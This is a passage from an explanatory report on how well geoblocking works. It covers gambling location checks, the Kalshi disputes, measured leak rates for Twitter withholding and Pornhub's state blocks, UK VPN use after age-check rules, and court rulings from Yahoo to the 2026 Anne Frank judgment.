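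Pennsylvania also requires repeat checks after login, every 20 minutes, or every five minutes within a mile of the border. For players on mobile connections, the interval depends on how soon they could leave the state at 65 miles per hour, so a player ten miles from the border needs another check after about nine minutes. The Connecticut Administrative Code's *Geofencing* section uses 70 miles per hour and also requires a check whenever the IP address changes. Under Connecticut's rules, people outside the state can still log in and withdraw money, but they cannot bet.

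Both states require sites to detect and block proxies, fake-location apps and programs that control a computer remotely. Sites must also block phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, because these phones can more easily report false data. Maryland Lottery and Gaming (2025) proposed field tests of such systems, in which testers would place bets at varying distances from the border and while crossing it. Apple's October 2026 rules also require gambling apps to block use wherever they have no license, according to GISuser's *How Geolocation Tech Decides Where You Can Gamble Online* (2026).

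A dispute in Nevada shows how a geoblock that relies on IP addresses alone can fail. Kalshi runs an exchange where people trade contracts on the outcome of sports matches, elections and other events. In May 2026 a state court ordered it to keep such contracts from anyone in Nevada, and Kalshi built its own geoblock. Helling (2026) reports in *Nevada Gaming Regulators Escalate Kalshi Litigation With Contempt Request* that state investigators then bought contracts from inside Nevada on eight occasions over four days. They did so without VPNs, according to O'Boyle (2026) in *Nevada Says Kalshi Geofence Doesn’t Work*. In its court filing, Nevada cited an estimate that IP-based blocking of a single state succeeds 55 to 80 percent of the time. The state chose that estimate to support its case, but the large errors that Nabi and colleagues measured on mobile networks make it plausible.

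Kalshi complained that Nevada would not share details of the eight trades, but in July it admitted that investigators had been able to trade from inside the state. The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026) announced that Kalshi had agreed to install a commercial system that combines several signals. In August investigators got through again, using an older version of Kalshi's app that had no location check. According to The Nevada Independent's *Control board*, Kalshi replied that the investigators had lied about where they lived and that at least one had worked around its restrictions. Whether or not that is true, precise signals don't help if users can enter the service without a location check.

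Most figures on blocked attempts come from GeoComply, a company that checks locations for betting sites and supplied Kalshi's new system. *Vermont Legal Sportsbook Engagement* (GeoComply, 2022) reports that in 30 days of 2022 the company blocked over 18,000 checks from people in Vermont trying to reach legal betting sites elsewhere. About two thirds were for sites in neighboring New York. GeoComply (2025) counted 126,933 checks from Alaska between January 2024 and May 2025, all of which ended in a refusal to take bets.

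These numbers are higher than the number of people who tried to cheat, since one person can trigger many checks. The Vermont total came from about 3,200 usernames, some of which may have belonged to travelers who opened an app out of habit. The numbers also cover only blocked attempts, so they don't show how many others succeeded.

Location checks at betting sites sometimes fail. On October 23, 2025, BetMGM's Massachusetts site accepted 126 bets from 65 accounts outside the state, according to regulators' memos described in *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026). The Associated Press (2019) reported that New Jersey fined another company $25,000 after a gambler in Nevada, who lost $29, edited code in his browser so that he appeared to be in New Jersey.

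### What strict checks cost

A single check costs little. An expert who spoke to InGame, a gambling industry news site, used a penny per check as an example and assumed 11 checks per user per month, or 11 cents. But large services run many checks. GeoComply logged 99.8 million on September 13, 2026, the first Sunday of the football season (Tupikova, 2026, *GeoComply Logged 99.8m Checks on the First NFL Sunday*). At a penny each, those checks would have cost the betting sites about $1 million, though large customers probably pay less. Betting sites can recover the cost from their customers' losses, but a free social network would have to pay for a check each time someone opened it to read a post.

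The loss of privacy is harder to measure in money. GeoComply uses more than 800 data points to confirm where a player is, according to iGaming Suppliers' *GeoComply releases Super Bowl LVIII betting activity figures*. In New Jersey, players must consent to the monitoring and recording of their location. Under the Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Geolocation and Remote Access* rules, the company that checks locations must give the data to a state official in real time. A gambler may accept this in order to bet legally, but a similar record could endanger someone in Turkey trying to read a withheld post about the government. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that even X's country labels expose users to transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad.

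Strict systems also block people who are entitled to use the service. When New Jersey began online gambling in 2013, the location software rejected many players who were inside the state. GeoComply's chief executive told Online Poker Report (2014) that the success rate had reached 95 percent by January 2014, so about one check in twenty still failed. Software has presumably improved since, but some refusals of eligible users are deliberate. Massachusetts regulators faulted BetMGM for accepting three bets from people who were inside the state but too close to its border, and 190 more from people whose devices or software should have led to a refusal.

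### When it is unclear where a user is

Even a perfect signal would not settle every case for travelers, because a law may apply to the people who are in a country or to the people who live there. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *General requirements for Internet and mobile gaming* allow bets only from people physically in the state, so a visitor from Texas may bet in New Jersey, but a New Jersey resident may not bet while on vacation in Texas. By the same test, an American tourist in Munich should not see a post that X withholds in Germany. But mobile operators usually route a roaming customer's traffic through the home network, so the tourist's phone would usually keep an American IP address, and X would show the post if it relied on that address.

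Signals that show a user's ties to a country can place an expatriate in the wrong one. A Turkish journalist in exile in Berlin may still have a Turkish phone number and bank card. If X relied on these, it would hide posts that the journalist may lawfully read in Germany.

The Kalshi disputes show courts and companies switching between the two tests, residence and location. In March 2026 the Nevada court ordered Kalshi to stop residents of the state from trading, and in May it extended the order to anyone located there. In Michigan that summer, Kalshi blocked sports contracts by registered address, InGame reported. That would stop a Michigan resident on a trip to Ohio but not an Ohio resident on a trip to Detroit. On September 1 a court ordered Kalshi to use location in Michigan too (Tupikova, 2026, *Michigan Orders Kalshi to Geofence and Raises the Penalty*).

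In a border town, people who live a few meters apart may be under different laws. GeoComply's map of bets on Super Bowl Sunday in 2024 showed accepted bets in Kansas and refused ones just across the street in Missouri. An IP database is not precise enough to separate the two sides of that street. Some legal boundaries are even harder to apply. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked Kalshi's sports contracts on the lands of four tribes within New Mexico, according to ReadWrite's *Judge orders Kalshi to geofence four New Mexico tribes* (2026).

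Some users appear to be in another country without intending to. Many companies send all their employees' traffic through one office for security, so someone working in Munich for a Chicago firm may seem to be in Chicago. If X withholds a post in Germany, this person will still see it, without having tried to evade the block. Someone in Chicago whose employer routes traffic through Munich would not see the post, even though American law protects it. A strict betting site would probably turn both away for using a proxy.

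A person can also act for someone elsewhere. In August 2026 an American podcaster said on his show that he had placed bets in Massachusetts through an acquaintance who was there. The betting company FanDuel told regulators that the matter involved 22 bets worth $21,800. A location check could correctly place the acquaintance in Massachusetts without detecting that the person choosing the bets was somewhere else.

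A cloud server can serve the same purpose as the acquaintance. Someone in Munich can rent a computer in Virginia, or use an AI agent that runs on one, and have it open a post that X withholds in Germany. X would correctly detect that the request came from a computer in Virginia. Gambling regulators deal with this by making sites block remote-control programs and virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Few people need a rented server to place a bet, so the rule harms hardly anyone. AI developers could not easily copy it, because many of their customers are businesses whose own servers send the requests. The developer may know where such a server is but have no information about the person typing the question.

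## How much gets through

A post that X withholds in Germany can still reach a reader in Munich in four ways. X may misidentify the reader's country. The reader may get around the restriction, usually with a VPN. Someone may have copied the post to a place the restriction does not cover, such as another social network. Or X may not have applied the restriction to every version of its service.

Copies are hard to deal with because officials have to name exact posts. A retweet disappears along with the original, but a screenshot of the post is a new item with no country code. X will show it in Germany until someone notices it and sends another demand. If the copy is on a different service, X can do nothing about it.

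If a geoblock misses one version of a company's own service, people with no technical skill can get in through that version until the company fixes it. The fix is fairly easy. Nevada's investigators got past Kalshi's geoblock through an old version of its app.

### A worked example

The leak rate is the share of attempts made inside a country that succeed in reaching material restricted there. As an invented example, suppose that of the people in Germany who try to open a withheld post, X mistakenly places 1 percent in another country, 10 percent use a VPN, and 5 percent find a copy. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that VPN users are no more likely than anyone else to find a copy.

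A reader fails to see the post only if all three routes fail. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85, so the leak rate is about 15 percent. Adding the three percentages gives 16, which is slightly too high because it counts readers with two routes twice.

The chances are probably not independent, since someone who knows how to use a VPN may also be good at finding copies. With numbers this small, the overlap makes little difference. The leak rate would be 10 percent if everyone who found a copy or appeared to be abroad also used a VPN, and 16 percent if nobody had more than one route.

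VPN use, the largest of the three numbers, affects the leak rate most. Halving it would cut the rate from 15.4 percent to below 11 percent, while locating every user perfectly would let X cut it only to 14.5 percent. A version of the service that ignores the withholding can have a larger effect than both. If one reader in five used such an app, the leak rate would rise to 32 percent.

The percentages must also describe the people who try to see the post, not the whole population. If 10 percent of Germans used VPNs, but people looking for banned posts were three times as likely to use one, the leak rate would be 34 percent. However, many people who see a post on X come across it in their feed without looking for it. Few of them would go to any trouble to find it, so withholding should work much better against chance encounters than against searches.

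### When 15 percent is too much

A 15 percent leak rate can be good or useless, depending on how the harm arises. If harm grows in proportion to the number of viewers, withholding prevents 85 percent of it. That is a reasonable assumption for the Ohio post that denies the Holocaust. If 15,000 people in Germany read it instead of 100,000, the law has achieved most of its purpose.

For some material, one person getting past the block is enough to do the damage. Suppose a post withheld in one country reveals the new address of a protected witness, and 100 people there are determined to find it. If each independently has a 5 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. With only 14 such people, the probability is still above 50 percent.

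To keep the chance that at least one of 100 people succeeds to 10 percent, X would have to reduce each person's chance to about one in a thousand. The error rate of location databases alone might exceed that. The calculation again assumes that each person's outcome is independent, and that assumption matters much more here. If all 100 people relied on the same method, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeded could be as low as 5 percent. But a person who fails can try again, and a person who succeeds can send the address to the others.

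A suicide forum, such as the one the British regulator has pursued, is closer to the witness case than to the Ohio post, because letting even one more reader through may lead to a death.

Rumors behave differently again, because each reader can create more readers. Suppose each person who sees a false rumor would normally pass it on to five others. If withholding blocks 85 percent of those readings, each reader produces only 0.75 new ones, and the rumor dies out after reaching about four readers in total for every initial one. If each person would normally pass it on to eight others, the same 15 percent leak rate gives 1.2 new readers for each existing one, and the rumor keeps growing.

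### What happened to withheld accounts

Outsiders can rarely measure a leak rate on Twitter, because they cannot see who tried to open a withheld post. Tanash and colleagues considered Twitter's withholding relatively easy to get around but could not measure how many users did.

Çetinkaya and Elmas instead measured what happened to accounts after Twitter withheld them. From the dataset that Elmas and colleagues had published, they selected 197 wholly withheld accounts with enough posts before and after the restriction. They paired each with a randomly chosen comparison account that had no withheld posts and a follower count within 10 percent of the withheld account's. Comparison accounts have no withholding date, so the researchers used the midpoint of each account's activity. They compared the 30 days before the date with the 30 days after it, and repeated the test for periods of up to 150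 days.

| Daily figure, 30-day periods | Withheld accounts: before | Withheld accounts: after | Comparison accounts: before | Comparison accounts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets received (median) | 24 | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| Likes received (median) | 20 | 15 | 44 | 50 |
| New followers | 140 | 15 | 65 | 56 |
| Posts written | 86 | 54 | 62 | 56 |

Retweets and likes fell by a quarter, and the gain in followers fell by almost 90 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that existing followers already know about the account, and many may live abroad or know a way around the restriction. A potential new follower in Turkey first has to find an account that Twitter is hiding.

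Fewer posts by the account holders may explain some of the drop in retweets and likes, but not all of it. Over 150 days their output rose from 40 to 55 posts a day, while retweets fell from 20 to 15.

The comparison accounts are a weak control. They match the withheld accounts in follower count but not necessarily in language, subject or posting habits, as Çetinkaya and Elmas acknowledge. Before the restriction, the withheld accounts were gaining followers more than twice as fast as the comparison accounts. If authorities tend to act when an account is attracting unusual attention, its growth would probably have slowed even without the restriction. Growth slowed for the comparison accounts too, by 14 percent over 30 days and by about a third over 150 days. It slowed much more for the withheld accounts, so withholding probably caused most of their slowdown, but the exact share is uncertain.

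The data also limited the study. The researchers worked from a 1 percent sample of posts, had to estimate when Twitter withheld each account, and had no data on how many people viewed a post. They excluded accounts with fewer than two posts in either of the initial 30-day periods, so the study left out anyone who stopped posting after the restriction. That could make withholding look less damaging than it was.

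Most importantly, the figures for retweets and likes cover the whole world. If four fifths of an account's retweets came from Turkey and the restriction worked perfectly there, retweets should fall by 80 percent. A fall of 25 percent could mean that most of the retweets came from abroad, or that many people in Turkey could still see the posts. The study therefore measures how many retweets and likes an account loses, but not the leak rate.

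Location also matters for the 38 Russian accounts that Twitter withheld across the EU after the invasion of Ukraine. Çetinkaya and Elmas found no statistically significant overall effect on them. With so few accounts, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, and the overall result combines accounts with very different audiences. Most of the accounts aimed at EU readers grew more slowly afterward, like those in the main study. The accounts of Sputnik Serbia and the Russian channel REN TV, whose audiences are mostly outside the EU, kept gaining followers, though more slowly.

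RT's Arabic account went from gaining followers to losing them, which an EU restriction does not easily explain. The war may have changed opinions of Russian media. The researchers did not use a comparison group for the Russian accounts, so they could not separate the effect of withholding from that of the war.

Onur Varol reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Varol's analysis, cited by Elmas and colleagues, found that withheld tweets still reached a broad audience. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Analyzing Social Big Data to Study Online Discourse and Its Manipulation*, Varol calls government-mandated censorship "ineffective" and reports that it even correlates with rising popularity.

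Both findings can be true because Çetinkaya and Elmas compared an account's audience with its earlier audience, while Varol asked whether withheld posts still had an audience at all. An account that goes from 24 retweets a day to 18 has lost a quarter of them but still reaches many people. Some of those people are abroad, where Twitter never meant to hide the posts. A government will consider this a failure if it wants to silence an author everywhere, but may not if it only wants to keep a post from its own public.

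The correlation between censorship and popularity cannot alone show which came first. Suppressing a post can draw attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect, but officials are also more likely to notice a post that is already spreading.

### What Americans did when Pornhub blocked their state

American age-check laws allow a more direct measurement. Since 2023, 25 states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. In most of these states, Pornhub, the largest such site, instead blocked all visitors with local IP addresses. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

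*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a panel of about 550,000 adult internet users who had agreed to install tracking software. The software runs on the user's device, so it records a visit to Pornhub even if the user connects through a VPN. The researchers also knew where each device was registered, so they could compare users in a state where Pornhub had just closed with users in states where it was still open.

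Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54 percent in the blocked states. Brown and colleagues attribute nearly all of the remaining 46 percent to VPNs, though they could not observe VPN use directly. Some of that time may have gone to reading the page that announced the block. But such visits should have become rarer as people learned about the block, and the remaining time stayed steady over the eight weeks they measured.

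The researchers then looked at the 25 most popular pornography sites together. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to the unrestricted sites, and only 10 disappeared.

The restriction did much worse in these results than in the worked example. Of the time users had spent viewing the sites that restricted access, they kept 59 percent by using VPNs and moved another 21 percent elsewhere, for a leak rate of about 80 percent by viewing time.

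The share that gets through would probably be lower if measured in people instead of viewing time, because viewing time is very unequal. Among the devices that visited any adult site, the most active third spent an average of 36.8 minutes a week there, and the least active third less than ten seconds. A few heavy users with VPNs could therefore account for most of the remaining hours, while most occasional visitors gave up. The panel also differs from the general public, since desktop computers made up 87 percent of the devices, although most people watch pornography on phones. The software also did not record private browsing.

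The laws aim to protect children, but the panel included only adults, and the indirect evidence about children is contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. This suggests that teenagers would get around a block easily. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the reverse. Every hour of viewing the adults lost was overblocking, since the laws allow them to watch.

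*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in internet searches. It used Google data to compare states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of states that did not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent.

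These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting the second from the first does not show how much viewing stopped. According to the American magazine Reason, the researchers also caution that search data show what people looked for, not what they did afterward. Brown and colleagues add that Google infers a searcher's state from the IP address, so a Texan who turns on a VPN and then searches for Pornhub may be counted in another state. Some of the 51 percent may therefore reflect VPN use rather than compliance.

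### VPN use in Britain after July 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks for pornography and other harmful material since July 25, 2025. British adults can still use a site after passing a check, so they have less reason to use a VPN than adults in an American state where Pornhub blocks everyone. But many people do not want to show an identity document or their face to a pornography site.

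VPN use jumped immediately. According to The Independent, daily users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then declined to around 900,000 in November, still nearly 40 percent above the original level. Pornhub lost 31 percent of its British visitors between July and August. The regulator Ofcom suggested that both changes might come from "visitors' unwillingness or inability to complete the age assurance check".

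The user numbers are estimates. Ofcom told ISPreview, a British broadband news site, that its supplier combines several sources to train models that estimate use. *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, published by Ofcom, names the supplier as Apptopia. The figures cover VPN apps and do not show whether the new users were adults or children, or which sites they visited.

Later figures also suggest that some of the increase lasted. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* cites over two million VPN downloads in August 2025 and close to 800,000 a month by April 2026, still well above the level before the law. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because someone who tries three apps adds three to the total.

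The best evidence on children comes from a survey that the British government commissioned. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Twenty-six percent had used a VPN at some time, and 10 percent of all the children had got past an age check by changing their apparent location. The questions often mentioned "settings or tools" instead of VPNs, to avoid teaching children how to get past the checks.

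A much larger group, 37 percent, had chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check. So in Britain, as in the United States, services that ignore the law or fall outside it seem to matter at least as much as VPNs. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) supports this. Britain's ten most popular pornography sites all have age checks now, but almost half of the pornography services that children visit have none.

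Ofcom also concluded that circumvention "appears low". Although 39 percent of the children in the BMG survey had got past at least one age check, most of these cases apparently involved simple checks, such as ticking a box or entering a date of birth, which Ofcom does not consider effective. Both findings rely partly on what children were willing to admit. In the BMG survey, a parent usually answered first and then passed the device to the child, which may have discouraged some children from admitting that they had got past a check.

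The survey also somewhat supports the idea that restrictions work best against chance encounters. Of the children who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40 percent said they came across it while scrolling, and 25 percent said they searched for it. A determined teenager can find a site without checks, but a check on a large social network can still protect a child who isn't looking for such content.

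### Attempts to restrict VPNs

Some legislators have responded by targeting VPNs. *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* (Jones, 2026) describes Utah's attempt to make pornography sites potentially liable when minors use a VPN to avoid an age check. A site cannot tell which VPN users are in Utah, so to be safe it would have to check the age of everyone who appears to use a VPN, or of every visitor in the world. Utah's rule could then affect people far outside Utah, which geoblocks are supposed to prevent.

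The British government considered restricting VPNs to enforce its planned limits on teenagers' use of social media, but dropped the idea in July 2026. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's own research had found that children use VPNs for privacy and not to avoid age checks. The BMG survey, published two days earlier, is less clear-cut. Among children who had used a VPN, 30 percent cited privacy, the most common reason, and 22 percent said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games (they could give several reasons). That 22 percent is only about 7 percent of all children in the age group, so restricting VPNs would have affected many users to stop a small number of children from reaching such content.

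Critics argue that such restrictions cannot work at all. Carl Dong, who runs a VPN company, told Jones that anyone can set up a private VPN in ten minutes for four dollars. An executive at a privacy-focused cryptocurrency wallet company pointed out that even China, which controls its internet providers, struggles to enforce its bans. Both sell privacy tools and have an interest in the outcome, but the technical point is sound. A government can make VPNs harder to get, but eliminating them would require a degree of surveillance that most democracies do not accept.

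A restriction could still have some effect. Although Pornhub's block was easy to get around, some people stopped watching. A ban on the main VPN apps would probably discourage more people. Dong warns that it could also push casual users toward free VPNs that sell their data.

The American browsing figures allow a rough estimate of what a VPN ban could achieve. Of the 20 hours that people no longer spent on the blocked sites, half moved to other sites and half disappeared. If a perfect ban split the 30 VPN hours in the same way, the total reduction would rise from 10 hours in every 100 to 25. The other 75 would continue on sites that ignore the law. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because people who go to the trouble of using a VPN are also likely to look for another site.

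Brown and colleagues discuss an alternative in which a phone or computer stores its owner's verified age and sends it to each adult site. A VPN would not hide the owner's age, so this could reduce circumvention. But a site that already ignores age-check laws could ignore the signal too.

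## When the law accepts a geoblock that can be evaded

No geoblock stops every reader, so a court that orders X to keep a post from readers in Germany has to decide what happens if someone in Munich reads it anyway. Under a strict standard, X breaches the order if anyone in Germany gets past the block. Under a reasonable-measures standard, X complies if it takes sensible precautions or uses the best available technology, even if some readers still get through. Under a worldwide standard, X must remove the post for everyone.

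In practice, the strict standard has the same effect as requiring worldwide removal. No geoblock stops everyone, so if X is liable whenever someone gets past the block, it can avoid liability only by removing the post everywhere. Much of the case law since 2000 concerns whether one country's courts may order worldwide removal.

### Yahoo and its French users

In 2000, sellers on Yahoo's American auction site offered nearly 2,000 Nazi objects, including flags and daggers with swastikas. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects. The League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students sued, and in May a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible" access to the auctions. Read literally, the order set a strict standard that a block would fail if anyone could evade it.

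Yahoo replied that a French court had no jurisdiction over it, that no technology could do what the judge asked, and that trying would cost too much. Gomez rejected the first objection in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), partly because Yahoo showed advertisements in French to people who opened the auction site from France. The advertisements also undermined the second objection, since Yahoo was evidently already estimating where its visitors were.

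The court asked three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, what was technically possible. The French association of internet providers, whose members served 87 percent of people who went online from home, told the experts that 20.57 percent of its members' connections used addresses that did not look French. Multiplying the remaining 79.43 percent by 87 percent gives 69 percent, and the experts estimated that Yahoo could match about 70 percent of French users' addresses to a provider in France.

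Most of the exceptions arose from how people connected to the internet, not from evasion. Customers of AOL, then a large internet provider, appeared to be in Virginia, and employees of multinational companies appeared to be wherever their company's network connected to the internet. A few people used "anonymizers", forerunners of today's VPN services. The experts warned that the share of users whose location they could identify might fall.

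For users whose country could not be determined from their IP addresses, the experts considered a sworn declaration of nationality, which Yahoo would request once and store in a cookie. The court relied on an estimate that the two methods together would identify close to 90 percent of French users.

On November 20, 2000, Gomez confirmed the order and gave Yahoo three months to comply. After that it would owe $13,000 a day, according to the Associated Press story in News On 6's *Yahoo! Ordered To Block French Users* (2000). Although the order still referred to making access impossible, the judge had accepted that Yahoo could not do so for every user. He was asking for the measures the experts considered feasible, so the case falls under the reasonable-measures standard.

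The outcome was nevertheless close to worldwide removal. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions for all users, but denied that the French ruling was the reason. It also sued in California, where a federal court refused in November 2001 to uphold the French order over speech that was legal in the United States. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2004, ruling that American courts lacked jurisdiction over the French groups, according to a list of rulings kept by EFF, an American digital-rights organization. A larger panel of the same court ended the case in 2006 without deciding whether an American court would enforce such an order.

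### Google's search results

Nineteen years later, a similar dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed these links only from its European sites, such as google.fr, so anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, demanded that Google remove them from every version of its search engine.

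Google offered a geoblock instead. It would hide the links on every version of Google from anyone whose IP address placed them in the same country as the person who had complained. Courthouse News reported that the CNIL objected to this proposal too and fined Google €100,000 in 2016. The regulator was in effect asking Google to hide the links worldwide.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine that grants a request to remove links must remove them from its versions for all EU countries, but that EU law does not require it to remove them worldwide. If necessary, the search engine must also take measures that prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions, or at least "seriously discourage" them from doing so. The court took that phrase from earlier rulings, one of which concerned an Austrian internet provider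 that had to block a site with pirated films. The court thus extended a test it had developed for network blocking to geoblocks that a service applies itself.

"Seriously discouraging" is a weaker requirement than Gomez's "make impossible", so this case falls under the reasonable-measures standard. But the court did not say how many people a measure has to discourage, and it left the French courts to judge whether Google had done enough. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020.

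Under the ruling, EU law does not require worldwide removal, but a national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

### Two orders with worldwide reach

Nine days after the Google ruling, the same court decided a case about Facebook. A user had shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek with a comment calling her a "lousy traitor of the people". A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop distributing the comment, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court then asked whether EU law allowed a broader order.

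In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice held that national courts may order a platform to remove a defamatory post worldwide, within the limits of international law. They may also order it to remove other posts that repeat the statement in essentially the same terms, but only if the platform does not have to judge for itself whether a reworded post is defamatory and can therefore use software to find the copies.

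This judgment allows worldwide orders but does not require them. The judges were interpreting a directive that bars countries from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, and they found nothing in it that limits an order to one country. They did not examine whether Facebook's geoblock in Austria worked. An Austrian judge can therefore accept a geoblock or, on finding it inadequate, issue a broader order.

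Canada's Supreme Court had already gone further. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabeling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results on google.ca, but Datalink moved the material to new pages.

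In *Google Inc. v Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), seven of nine judges upheld an order for Google to remove Datalink's sites from its results worldwide. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that the Internet "has no borders". Canadians could easily find the sites through other versions of Google, and most of Datalink's sales were abroad anyway.

The second reason is more important. A perfect geoblock around Canada would not have protected Equustek, because purchases in other countries also harmed it. The case supports worldwide removal where the harm is worldwide, as with a stolen trade secret, but supports it less where a country wants to protect only people inside its borders. Google's partial removal was also a weak test of geoblocking, because Canadians could get around it by going to google.com.

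The majority considered a conflict with foreign law theoretical and invited Google to return if a real one arose. Later in 2017, a federal court in California granted Google's request to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The court in British Columbia still declined to change its order in 2018, because the American ruling did not show that obeying it would force Google to break American law.

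### A geoblock that was missing and one that leaked

*Spanski Enterprises v Telewizja Polska* (2018) comes closest to the strict standard, but the facts were unusual. Spanski, a Canadian company, held the exclusive rights to show certain Polish public television programs in North and South America. The Polish broadcaster, TVP, offered programs on its website and was supposed to geoblock these for American viewers, but it failed to do so for 51 episodes. TVP argued that American copyright law did not apply to its actions in Poland, where it ran the website.

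The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It held that TVP infringed the American right to perform the work in public by sending episodes from Poland to screens in the United States. The court upheld damages of $3,060,000, or $60,000 per episode.

The case does not establish what happens to a broadcaster whose viewers evade a working geoblock. TVP would have lost under the reasonable-measures standard too, because the trial judge had found that its own employees took deliberate steps that left the episodes open to Americans, even those without a VPN. Still, American copyright law does not generally excuse an infringer for having meant well, and a broadcaster could read the judgment as making it liable for any program that reaches an American viewer.

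An Australian judge faced that question in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church during a livestreamed service. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X hid them in Australia. The Commissioner called this insufficient because Australians with VPNs could still watch the video, and her lawyers told the court that about a quarter of the population used VPNs.

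Australia's Online Safety Act seems to combine two standards. Material counts as removed only if no user in Australia can reach it, which is strict. But the service must take "all reasonable steps" to achieve this, and the court decided the case on those words.

At first the Federal Court ordered X to hide the posts from everyone for a few weeks. On May 13 Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. He accepted that worldwide removal might be a reasonable step in the everyday sense, since X could carry it out and it would serve the purpose of the law. But he doubted that the Australian parliament had meant to let a regulator decide what people in every other country could see on an American company's service. He reasoned that most countries would probably ignore such an order, and that countries normally interpret their laws to respect one another's authority.

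Kennett was ruling on a temporary order, so he did not finally decide what the Act requires, and the Commissioner dropped the case in June. Kennett's reasoning still shows how the words "reasonable steps" can allow a geoblock that users can evade, even where the regulator has evidence of widespread VPN use. A step may be unreasonable because of its effects abroad, even if it would work well domestically.

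### The Anne Frank manuscripts

The most detailed answer so far comes from a dispute over Anne Frank's diary. The Anne Frank Fund, which her father founded, owns the copyright. Parts of her work remain protected in the Netherlands until 2037 because of transitional rules in Dutch law, but are out of copyright in Belgium and other EU countries.

In September 2021 a Belgian-registered association put a free scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts online, in Dutch. It had prepared the edition with the Anne Frank Foundation, which runs the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The site blocked visitors whose IP addresses placed them in the Netherlands or another country where the manuscripts were under copyright. Other visitors had to click a box declaring that they were in a permitted country.

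The Fund sued all three organizations for infringing its copyright in the Netherlands, where a reader with a VPN could still open the site. Two Dutch courts refused an interim ban because the defendants had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Fund appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reasoned that if the mere possibility of evasion counted as infringement, a copyright owner in one country could in practice keep a work off the internet across the EU. Otherwise, the court thought, the owner might be unable to enforce its rights even in the country where they still existed. The court sent the question to the Court of Justice, which answered on July 9, 2026.

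#### Whom a website addresses

EU law gives copyright owners control over "communication to the public", which requires an act of communication and a public that receives it. The main issue was whether the edition's public included readers in the Netherlands.

In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied reasoning from cases about copyright owners to someone who publishes another person's work. In those cases, an owner who puts a work on an open website is taken to intend it for every internet user, while an owner who adds effective technical barriers intends it for a limited group. Similarly, an effective geoblock shows that the publisher does not intend the work for people in the blocked country, so those people are not part of its public, even if some of them evade the block.

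This also means that anyone who publishes a work online, and who knows or should know that it is still protected in one EU country, must use effective measures to limit access to the countries where it is not protected. The publisher cannot rely on readers elsewhere to stay away.

#### What makes a geoblock effective

According to the judgment, a measure can be effective without working perfectly, but it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. A court must ask whether another measure would protect the copyright owner about as well while interfering less with lawful users, and what each would cost. It must also consider current technology, the ways around the measure, and the fact that copyright stops at national borders.

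The court concluded that, for a free website like this one, a geoblock "would seem to be effective" if it is state of the art and in principle keeps out people in the protected country. The possibility of using a VPN cannot be decisive "in itself and in all circumstances".

The court was concerned about the effect on other countries. If a VPN were enough to make any geoblock ineffective, the association would have had to take the manuscripts offline for readers in Belgium, who are entitled to read them. The Fund would then have been using its Dutch copyright to control reading in a country where it had none. The same concern had led the Australian judge to reject worldwide removal, although the European court described it as a fair balance between property and freedom of information.

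The judges also considered stricter methods, such as requiring a password or subscription, or offering access like that on library computers. These might protect the Fund better, but they would deny readers in Belgium and elsewhere the free and open access they were entitled to. A geoblock is therefore not ineffective just because a publisher could use a stricter method.

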